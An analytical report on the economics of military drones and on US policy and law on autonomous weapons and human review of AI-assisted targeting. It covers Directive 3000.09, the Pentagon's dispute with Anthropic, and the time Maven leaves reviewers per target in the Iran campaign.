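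Aircraft spend part of each flight travelling to and from the area they watch. Suppose the journey takes three hours each way. A Global Hawk flying for 30 hours would spend 24 of them watching, at a life-cycle cost of $44,000 per hour of watching. A P-8 flying for ten hours would watch for only four, at about $106,000 per hour. The Global Hawk, which is 17 per cent cheaper per flying hour, would then be 58 per cent cheaper per hour of watching.

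The P-8 could be better value for a different task. If its crew could identify a ship in one pass while a Global Hawk needed several, the drone's extra flying hours would cancel out its cost advantage. The P-8 can also carry more equipment, and CBO notes that having people aboard may make some missions more likely to succeed. Acquisition Talk suggests it would be fairer to compare the crewed E-11A with the EQ-4B, a version of the Global Hawk, because both relayed communications for troops.

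CBO's wider sample suggests that an aircraft's size and equipment can affect its recurring cost more than whether it has a crew. That cost was roughly $5,000 or less per flying hour for the uncrewed Predator and Reaper and for the RC-26, a small crewed turboprop. It was about $100,000 for the E-8, a large crewed radar aircraft.

### Replicator and the American price gap

Small attack drones usually fly once, so their purchase price matters much more than their yearly upkeep. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field several thousand expendable autonomous systems within two years. Steckler found that it had delivered only hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which circle until the operator chooses a target and then dive into it. They cost roughly $100,000 each, nearly as much as a junior American soldier costs in a year.

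The Pentagon had set aside about $500 million for the first round of purchases, according to FlightGlobal. That would have bought about 5,000 Switchblades if it had all gone on them. Replicator's former director said thousands more drones were on contract when he left in summer 2025, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported. But some of the chosen systems were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity, and others existed only as concepts, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Responsible Statecraft.

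Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Some Ukrainian models cost more, such as a drone with thermal imaging and AI guidance priced at 48,000 hryvnias, a little over $1,100, in Razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. The Switchblade 600 is not equivalent to these drones. It is larger and flies farther than most of them, but its early versions struggled against Russian jamming.

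Wages probably explain only a small part of the price gap. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer told Steckler that its average worker earned $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000. If a drone takes five hours to assemble, the labour costs about $16 in Ukraine and $156 in the United States. The $140 difference would matter for a $500 drone, but it is less than 3% of a $5,000 price.

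The limits on Chinese parts probably matter more. China dominates small-drone production and supplies many of the batteries and other components. American rules restrict the use of these components in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that the parts made building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". This cannot be true of every drone, because $400 worth of parts would then cost $40,000, and the Pentagon now buys whole drones for much less. Some drones on its approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries and controllers.

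Recent purchases show that the United States can buy drones at lower prices than Replicator's. *How Much Should a Military FPV Drone Cost?* (McNabb, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps asked companies for FPV drones at under $4,000 each. Drone Dominance, a larger Pentagon programme, planned to buy its first 30,000 drones at $5,000 each. It originally aimed to reduce the price to $2,300, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. By June 2026 the Department of War was aiming for about $3,000, still several times the price of a basic Ukrainian drone.

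### What a guidance module is worth

Better guidance can lower the cost of an attack even when it raises the price of each drone. The estimate mentioned earlier, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published in March 2025. Steckler prices one AI navigation module, made by The Fourth Law, at $300.

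The table applies the midpoints of those ranges to an assumed $500 drone that flies only once.

| | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one drone | $500 | $800 |
| Share reaching the target | 15% | 75% |
| Drones launched per success | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Cost per success | $3,300 | $1,070 |

The module raises the drone's price by 60 per cent but cuts the cost per success by about two-thirds. It would pay for itself if it raised the success rate from 15 per cent to just 24 per cent, so its exact price matters less than whether it works. CSIS puts the module's price at $50 to $100, which would reduce the cost per success further, to between $730 and $800.

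Skilled pilots gain much less from the module. CSIS found that they typically hit with 30 to 50 per cent of their drones without it. At 50 per cent, a success costs $1,000, so a $300 module that raised the rate to 75 per cent would slightly increase that cost. The module is worth most to an army that has too few skilled pilots and must send novices.

The module also saves labour. Suppose each flight takes two people an hour, and each person's time costs $60 an hour, about the US rate for an E-4. Labour then adds about $800 to the cost of each success without the module and $160 with it. The pilot still selects the target, so the saving does not come from removing human choice. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in half an hour to a day, although they still have to learn to fly the drone to the target area.

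The success rates are uncertain. CSIS based them on interviews, some with companies that sell the technology, and elsewhere describes the improvement as only three- to four-fold. Tripling a 15 per cent rate would give 45 per cent and a cost of about $1,780 per success. When the manufacturer Vyriy fitted The Fourth Law's module to a drone priced at about $448, the developers claimed two to four times as many hits for a price about 10 per cent higher. Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data. DroneXL (2026) calculated from the company's figures that a successful strike would cost roughly 40 to 70 per cent less, allowing for a price increase of up to 20 per cent.

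A drone that the software steers into a tank may miss the weak part of its armour, so destroying the tank may take more than one hit. With the figures in the table, software guidance would still be cheaper as long as a guided hit is at least about a third as likely to disable the target as a hit by a drone flown by hand.

The more expensive the drone, the more a module saves. With the same success rates, a $5,000 American drone would cost about $33,000 per success without a $300 module and about $7,100 with one. The United States therefore has more to gain financially from guidance modules than Ukraine, if they work as well on American drones.

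### Drone units in place of brigades

In CSIS's *Drone Substitutes*, Benjamin Jensen proposes replacing some large US infantry and armoured formations in Europe with drone units. Large surveillance drones would watch for a Russian offensive and could carry jammers or missiles, while smaller battalions would launch drone swarms against an advance. Jensen would put many of these units in the Army Reserve and National Guard, whose part-time soldiers cost less when they are not on active duty.

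Whether this would save money depends on what happened to the soldiers who left Europe. Jensen mentions Pentagon plans to withdraw as many as 10,000. If the Army cut 10,000 junior posts, it would save about $1.06 billion a year at the rates above, enough for about 350,000 drones at $3,000 each. If it brought the soldiers home and gave them other work, it would save only the extra cost of keeping them abroad. Jensen wants to free soldiers for other missions, which could be useful, but the Army would still be paying them.

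The reserve part of the plan is more promising. Suppose the Army wants one battalion of 500 people in the Baltic states at all times. If full-time battalions spend one year in three there, the Army needs three, or 1,500 full-time soldiers. If reserve battalions spend one year in five there and cost a fifth as much as full-time ones while at home, five of them would cost about the same as 900 full-time soldiers. But the reservists would have less time to practise, and the Army might have to buy five sets of equipment instead of three. Full-time battalions would also be available for other work between deployments.

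Jensen borrows the term "elasticity of substitution" from economics, where it measures how easily one input can replace another without reducing output. His main example is a drone that can switch between surveillance, jamming and attack. That flexibility might let the Army own fewer types of drone, but it does not show that drones can replace an armoured brigade, which can occupy a town as well as attack vehicles.

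Replacing lost drones could also push costs over budget. The large drones Jensen wants to keep are in the same general class as the Reapers that the Air Force lost over Iran, and Russia has extensive air defences. Jensen acknowledges that the change would have upfront costs and that the Army needs new ways to measure the cost-effectiveness of its units. He doesn't estimate the costs or the savings, so his proposal supports running trials but doesn't show that the Army would save money.

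At a conference during the Obama administration, Rudolph Ostovich, the Army's former aviation chief, said the Army had never managed to show that replacing soldiers with machines would save money. Breaking Defense reported that he also blamed the Army and Marine Corps for protecting their personnel numbers. The Army may have failed to show savings because the machines of the time needed too many people, or because the services had little reason to look for savings that would make them smaller. Ostovich expected tighter budgets to make the services reconsider.

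### Whether anyone keeps the savings

Personnel budgets have since grown. The Pentagon asked for about $192 billion for military personnel in fiscal 2027, up from $176 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Federal News Network's *DoD seeks to boost pay while cutting incentives, relocation funds in 2027* (2026). The Army's part rises from $69.8 billion to $74.5 billion. Machines may still have saved money, because soldiers are also becoming more expensive. The proposed pay rise would cost $5.8 billion, most of the $7 billion increase over 2026. To find a saving, an auditor would have to identify posts the services cut because machines had taken over the work.

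Armed forces may prefer to spend any savings on more machines. CSIS suggests that Ukraine could put the money saved by better guidance into research or specialised equipment. The Pentagon plans to buy more drones as prices fall. Under the targets it gave in June 2026, a phase of Drone Dominance would grow from 30,000 drones at $5,000 each to 150,000 at about $3,000. Spending per phase would triple from $150 million to about $450 million even though each drone would cost 40 per cent less, which is a reasonable choice for a force that has few such drones.

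Cheap drones can also be expensive in large numbers. Steckler reports that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 a day. At an assumed $500 each, they would cost $4.5 million a day, or about $1.6 billion a year. Achieving the same effect with artillery or infantry might still have cost more.

Even if a force spends the whole saving on more attacks, it may need fewer pilots. With $1 million a month, it could launch 2,000 of the $500 drones and expect 300 to reach a target. With guidance modules, the same money would buy 1,250 drones, of which about 940 would arrive. The number of flights would fall by more than a third, which would help an army short of pilots. But if pilots chose the wrong target one time in 50, the number of drones hitting wrong targets would rise from about six a month to 19.

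## What rules and law require of human decision-makers

How much human review a force can cut depends on its own rules and on the law. The main US rule for weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack, and neither does the law of armed conflict. Officials have described the directive as keeping a human in the loop, but it does not contain that phrase. The directive and the law both put duties on the people who design, approve and plan the use of weapons, but leave room to argue about how late in the process a person still has to decide.

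### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A weapon can meet this standard if people can use their judgment somewhere in the process. The directive does not specify when or how often they must do so, and it does not define "appropriate", a word it uses nearly two dozen times according to Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026).

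Other requirements are more definite. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from an operator. A drone sent to search four kilometres of road for an hour would therefore have to stop or request more time when the hour was up, but it would not need an operator's approval before hitting a lorry. A weapon's controls must also show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch its functions on and off.

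The directive allows autonomous weapons, which by definition can attack without an operator's approval. Yet in June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The official may have been counting the person who switches the weapon on, but most people would take the phrase to mean that somebody approves each attack.

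A weapon remains semi-autonomous if its operator has selected a specific group of targets, but a type of vehicle does not count as a group. Drones sent to attack a convoy of six lorries that an operator has picked out are semi-autonomous, while drones sent to attack any lorry of that model on the road are autonomous, because the software chooses which lorries to hit. The second order saves more labour, since nobody has to find the lorries first, but it puts the weapon in the category that needs approval from senior officials.

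The directive does not cover unarmed machines, such as a robot that only carries ammunition, or systems that are not weapons. It therefore probably does not cover software that proposes targets to a headquarters, whose staff then send piloted aircraft to bomb them. The staff might have as many targets to check as they would with autonomous drones, but the directive's standard of human judgment would not apply to the software.

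### The senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

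The officials have to verify that the weapon allows for human judgment, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before it enters service, they must also see evidence that it works under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

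However, they approve a weapon rather than each attack. A commander could use an approved weapon a thousand times without asking them again, provided each use stayed within the terms of the approval. The review therefore adds a fixed amount of work for each type of weapon and almost nothing to *r*, the number of reviewers needed per machine.

A commander short of operators may switch a drone to attacking without human permission only if the drone has approval for autonomous use or falls under an exemption. A weapon also needs a new review if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

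Four groups of weapons are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that are very fast or very numerous;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which could include jammers.

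The two defensive exemptions apply only when the targets are equipment, such as incoming missiles and drones. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles could matter to a force that is replacing crews. For example, a convoy of supply robots could carry guns that shoot down drones by themselves while one operator watches, without the three officials' approval. The rules of engagement would still have to specify when the guns may fire.

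The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", a term the directive does not define. In a long war, a severe shortage of operators might qualify.

In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that officials building weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects it surveyed included target recognition. The directive requires weapons to comply with the department's AI principles, so similar lapses could weaken the directive too.

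### What the law of armed conflict asks

The law of armed conflict applies regardless of a force's own policy. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the main rules on attacks. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The rule of distinction allows troops to attack combatants and military objects but not civilians, unless the civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. Troops considering an attack on the lorry on the road would need to establish whether it is carrying shells or flour.

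Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attacking a lorry full of shells could therefore be unlawful if it is next to a queue outside a bakery. Software might recognise the lorry equally well with or without the queue, but somebody still has to estimate how many people are nearby and how much military advantage destroying the lorry would bring, which depends on how the battle is going.

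The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive.

None of these rules requires a person to approve every shot. The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a commander can plan an attack that software completes, much as artillery crews fire at places they cannot see. But the commander has to know enough in advance about what the weapon will encounter. A commander can realistically know this if ten drones search two kilometres of road for an hour, but if they search 100 kilometres for a week, the estimate of who is on the road will soon be out of date. The law sets no limit on hours or kilometres, so much of the legal disagreement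 is about how large a single "attack" can be.

The duty to cancel an attack is hard to meet once a drone is out of contact, because nobody can recall it. A commander who expects jamming therefore has to judge before launch whether the situation could change, and may have to shorten the search or choose a different weapon.

The word "feasible" matters for forces that are short of people. Lawyers generally take it to mean practicable in the circumstances, so a commander with two reviewers might argue that checking more targets was not feasible. The counter-argument is that the commander could have launched fewer attacks.

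Philosophers whom Deveraux quotes doubt that machines can apply the principle of distinction to people. Leonard Kahn argues that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant, and Robert Sparrow argues that the answer depends on context, which is often political. But Sparrow accepts that robots could recognise surrender accurately in some kinds of warfare, and that in some roles the question seldom arises. Deveraux replies that commanders need not use autonomous weapons against people on foot. This answers much of the objection when the targets are radars or tanks, but not when they are lorries, whose drivers may be civilians.

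*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls the existing framework of norms "contested and incomplete". It considers several remedies, including limits built into the weapons and oversight throughout a system's life.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can set stricter limits than the law does, if its customer agrees. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, had a contract with the Pentagon that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon demanded to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the limits, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

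Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than Directive 3000.09. The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass the senior review, while the contract would have kept Claude out of lethal ones even if all three officials approved them. Under the Pentagon's wording, the only limits would be the law and the department's own policies, and the department can rewrite or waive those policies.

The Pentagon's side has a strong argument that a force takes a serious risk if it builds its operations around software that a company can withdraw during a war. The argument for Anthropic's side is that the law does not specify how much human judgment an attack needs, so a contract may be one of the few constraints that the department cannot change alone. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, considers it unresolved whether the company, the executive, the courts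 or Congress should decide where the limit lies.

### The order to rewrite the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump told agencies on 5 June to make sure that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system the armed forces rely on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Horowitz asks how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the leading AI companies.

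The memorandum also required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. It calls for AI that is reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition fits a human on the loop at least as well as a human in the loop. The published text sets no standard for human judgment over the use of force, though the memorandum also ordered a classified annex. The published text makes commanders accountable in a passage about civil liberties and unlawful surveillance, not attacks.

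The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the order could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. Horowitz, who was responsible for updating the directive as a Pentagon official in 2022, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. He had expected an update anyway because the technology was moving quickly, and he thought a clearer text could help the public understand the policy.

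In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned that a hurried update could weaken testing and lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also warned that an enemy could trick an autonomous weapon into harming civilians in a country that hosts American forces, so that the host would close its bases or airspace to them. He asked six questions, including how the department would prevent friendly fire and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and requested answers by 26 June.

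Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried, because he trusted the military to put reliability first. That trust is reasonable for failures that endanger the military's own troops or waste its weapons. The military's incentive is weaker when a weapon works as designed but its users accept a higher risk to civilians, and Gallego's questions about civilian harm are more useful in those cases.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September 2026 deadline. There were no prominent reports of a new version by early December, but the department could have completed one without publishing it. Meanwhile, it has been preparing to use more of these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

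The military's internal doctrine on choosing targets may have changed too. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Western coverage, describes a revised doctrine under which humans initiate actions for now. The doctrine reportedly allows for a later move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, which would shift people from in the loop to on the loop. A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the revision followed several years of study. Sputnik is a poor source on American plans, so the details may be wrong.

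### What Congress could add

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer of 2026. The rules were part of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate text described by NOTUS would forbid the armed forces from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid them from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

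The bill's wording is almost the same as the directive's, and neither explains it. But the bill would put the requirement into law, which only Congress can change, so the Pentagon could not drop it by rewriting a directive. The bill's requirement would also apply to planning, so it could cover software that proposes targets to a headquarters, which the directive probably does not cover. The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

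Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York who was behind some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, warned that any policy on AI could be out of date within six months. That is a good reason to leave technical standards to a directive, which is easier to change than a law. It applies less to whether a person must make lethal decisions, since the answer need not change with each new model.

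The House Armed Services Committee released the bill's final version on 8 December 2026, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). That version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was a new bill that both houses still had to pass. The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if the version that becomes law includes them.

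### Allies and the United Nations

Britain's policy is about as flexible as the American one. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision or limits set beforehand. France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons in 2021 but accepted those with some autonomous functions, as long as they stay under a commander's control.

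Governments have debated autonomous weapons for about a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and much of the argument has been about two phrases. "Meaningful human control" suggests that people stay involved throughout an attack. "Appropriate human judgment", which the United States prefers, is looser and concerns only the critical parts of an attack. Delegates have criticised both phrases as vague. In 2024 Russia rejected "meaningful human control" altogether, arguing that such terms have no general relation to law and politicise the talks.

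According to Deveraux, the talks had produced no binding agreement by January 2026. The group of government experts did agree in 2019 that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. In its 2023 report, the group called on states to limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits resemble those in the American directive, and a commander can set them all before launch.

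### Where a person can decide

A force can ask a person to approve each shot, each target, a class of targets or everything in a bounded area. Suppose that drones attack 40 enemy vehicles in one night and have to hit half of them twice, for a total of 60 strikes. Suppose also that approving one shot or one target takes two minutes. Approving a class of targets would take 20 minutes, because the reviewer would have to study the road and test how well the software recognises the vehicles. Approving an area would take an hour, because the reviewer would have to establish that no civilians are there.

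| What a person approves | Decisions | Review time | What the force gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shot | 60 | 120 minutes | Speed, and any attack after the link fails |
| Each target | 40 | 80 minutes | A fresh look before the second strike |
| A class of targets, such as one model of lorry | 1 | 20 minutes | A human look at each vehicle |
| Everything in a closed military area for a set time | 1 | 60 minutes | Any choice between the things inside |

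Approving targets instead of shots saves 40 minutes, but a drone may then strike a vehicle again after its crew have climbed out to surrender. Whether a person approves each target or each shot, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive. It therefore does not need the senior review, but the force needs a reviewer for every target.

Approving a class of targets takes the same time however many targets the drones find. If they found 400 lorries instead of 40, approving each one would take more than 13 hours, but approving the class would still take 20 minutes. With these figures, class approval saves labour whenever the drones find more than ten targets. It also lets them keep attacking when the enemy jams their link. But if the software is wrong about one vehicle in 20, two of the 40 will be wrong targets that nobody has looked at.

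Submarines are a much safer class of target than lorries, because few submarines are civilian and a great many lorries are. The US Navy's CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at them, but ignored surface ships.

Limiting an autonomous weapon to an area can be as safe as limiting it to a class of targets if everything in the area is military. In a paper for the UN talks in 2018, the United States compared an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fired at the same complex. An open road would not meet this condition, because civilians might drive down it.

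Commanders can combine these methods, for example by approving one model of lorry on one stretch of road for one hour. The limits on area and time add almost no work for a reviewer. If a civilian lorry uses the road every four hours on average, a one-hour search will encounter an average of 0.25 civilian lorries and an eight-hour search will encounter two. The Pentagon faced this problem with the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small weapon that searched for vehicles on the ground. Tests succeeded, but the department never put it into service. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, says the department's leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer.

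### The case for deciding before launch

Deveraux argues in a monograph published by the US Army War College that the debate focuses too much on the last moments of an attack. People design an autonomous weapon, give it a mission and choose where and when to use it, so in Deveraux's view a human is always in the loop. Deveraux thinks policy should spell out what those people must do before they launch the weapon. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons development in detail but gives commanders little guidance on use.

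The monograph proposes rules in four areas. Operators would need a special qualification, similar to the one for soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes. Orders would state which commanders can release which weapons. A division or higher headquarters would control weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion would control the less controversial ones. Staff would work through a checklist of limits, including the area, the types of target and how long a weapon may operate without contact. Units would report and investigate anything that went wrong.

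Deveraux would consider the requirement for human judgment met if a trained staff had planned a lawful attack in this way. This follows Work's principle that the requirement is met when the use of a weapon is tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Work considers direct control over every part of an engagement impractical and thinks it would overburden operators in combat.

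Deveraux's scenarios show where autonomy would save labour. In one, a headquarters does not have enough people and surveillance aircraft to watch every place where the enemy might hide rocket launchers, so it assigns people to some areas and sends autonomous weapons to search the others. In another, small drones form a screen around a unit and ram enemy drones. An operator normally supervises them on a tablet, but if the enemy is about to overrun the unit, the commander can let the operator stop watching and join the fight.

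A third scenario replaces a minefield with armed drones that circle over an area and attack armoured or tracked vehicles. Operators would monitor the drones unless distance, poor communications or "sheer manpower requirements" made that infeasible, in which case the drones could work unsupervised. A shortage of people would then be an accepted reason for removing supervision, and a force could create that shortage itself by cutting the staff who supervise.

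Defining the loop so that a human is always in it also means that every weapon passes the test, so only the limits in the checklist can separate a careful plan from a careless one. Some of Deveraux's examples set tight limits, such as attacking only tracked vehicles. One of the looser examples would let drones on an enemy supply route attack any group of three or more vehicles, which could include three buses carrying refugees. Deveraux mentions a ban on attacking people and wheeled vehicles as one option, but argues that allowing only easily recognised targets would make the weapons less useful.

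### The case for deciding at the moment of force

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, wants a person to make every lethal decision in close combat on the ground. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in the mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

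Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he would use it only to inform the human decision, because close combat is chaotic and the enemy hides among civilians. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge such scenes from behaviour and context, which Ramos believes AI cannot do. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler.

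His own story is not evidence that human approval prevents mistakes, since he gave the approval. AI may also not always be worse at reading a scene than a soldier after 20 hours of fighting. A better reason to decide late is that the person can use facts that did not exist when the staff planned the attack. A family may have moved into a house since the morning, or a crew may have put up their hands. Late approval also makes it easier to meet the legal duty to cancel an attack that has become unlawful.

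But a decision at the moment of force gives a person little control if they have only seconds to make it. Deveraux points out that operators of missile defences can often override the machine in theory but have hardly any time to do so, and may assume that it is right. Approval at that moment also requires a working communications link and a reviewer for every attack, so it saves the least labour and fails when the enemy jams the signal.

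Deveraux and Ramos would probably agree about a drone hunting an air-defence radar in a remote area, and disagree about one searching a road for lorries. The cases differ in how much can change between planning and impact. The radar is unlikely to become a civilian object in the half-hour after launch, but the traffic on the road may change completely. A force short of reviewers would therefore do least harm by approving attacks on targets like the radar in advance and keeping its reviewers for cases like the road.

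## Smaller targeting staffs and the quality of hurried review

Reviewers in a headquarters seldom see the target themselves, so they rely on files, maps and pictures that other people and machines have prepared. American commanders now use software for much of that preparation, which lets a small staff propose and approve many more targets than before. The 2026 air campaign against Iran was the largest test of this approach so far, and on its first day American missiles almost certainly hit a primary school.

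### From sensor data to an approved target

Suppose a satellite photographs a compound. An analyst notices a building with heavy doors, compares it with older pictures and intercepted messages, and concludes that it is a missile store. Other staff determine its coordinates, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and rank the building against other targets. A commander approves the attack, a unit fires, and analysts study new pictures to see what the strike hit.

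US doctrine separates two of the checks on a proposed target, vetting and validation. Vetting tests whether the intelligence is accurate, for example whether a building really is a missile store. Validation tests whether attacking the target would be lawful and useful, given that intelligence. If the intelligence is wrong, a lawyer can reason faultlessly during validation and still approve an attack on the wrong building.

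Staff can prepare a file on a fixed target months or years before a war and keep it in a database, where it may go out of date. When a missile launcher has just driven out of a shed, the information is fresh, but staff may have only minutes to check it.

The main American software for this work is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how Maven gathers data from many sensors, marks possible targets in images for analysts to examine, and carries each request for an attack along the chain of command. Without Maven, the Army staff who coordinate artillery and air strikes have no easy access to satellite images and handle the requests manually. In Iran, Maven also drew on radar signals and electronic communications to build a shared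 picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic's model Claude contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The two reports may describe the same output, since a point of interest becomes a target only when someone accepts it. Defense One (2026) reports that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets.

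### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure for the labour Maven saves comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the software. Probasco reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff and that many consider the most efficient in US history.

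The apparent 99 per cent cut in staff rests on a loose comparison. The corps practised on simulations and then fired live rounds at practice targets, while the Iraq cell was working in a war. The corps's figure of 20 covers only the members of its cell, but the 2,000 for Iraq may include analysts and support staff whose counterparts in the exercises were not counted.

Part of the support work for Maven moved to civilian contractors, as the maintenance of the littoral combat ship did. At least 21 software and AI companies, and possibly as many as 70, helped develop Maven in 90-day cycles of building, testing and revising. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers went back to the developers to improve it.

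Probasco's evidence comes from unattributed interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and from one exercise the research team attended. Probasco examines how the Army developed Maven and deliberately leaves out details of the system. The study supports the claim that a small cell can process targets very quickly, but is much weaker evidence that a small cell makes no more mistakes than a larger one.

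Army leaders hope the software will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If 20 people divided those decisions equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In 2024 C4ISRNET reported that the corps could pass a target digitally in under a minute. Faster transmission could leave more time for checking, but only if commanders do not use the time saved to attack more targets.

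Steckler gives figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the Maven programme. Computer vision, which recognises objects in images, raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures measure speed but do not show how many people checked the targets or how many they rejected.

### How long each reviewer has

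US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. These included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, according to the Arms Control Association. Processing all 13,000 would have taken more than four months at the old rate of 100 a day, and less than three days at 5,000 a day.

The time available for review depends on the number of reviewers at US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, and that number is not public. Suppose Centcom had 20 reviewers, as in the exercises, and each spent 12 hours a day on nothing but review. Together they would have 14,400 minutes a day. Suppose also that each target needed four checks of equal length, covering its location, the intelligence, the danger to civilians and the law, and that one commander gave final approval during a 12-hour shift.

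| Targets per day | Total staff time per target | Time for each of four checks | Time for the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (the average in Iran) | 42 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |

An analyst with ten minutes can read a summary and look at a recent picture, but probably cannot question the sources behind the summary. With 43 seconds, the analyst can do little more than confirm that the file looks complete. Hiring more analysts would allow longer checks, but the commander would gain time only by letting other officers approve some of the attacks.

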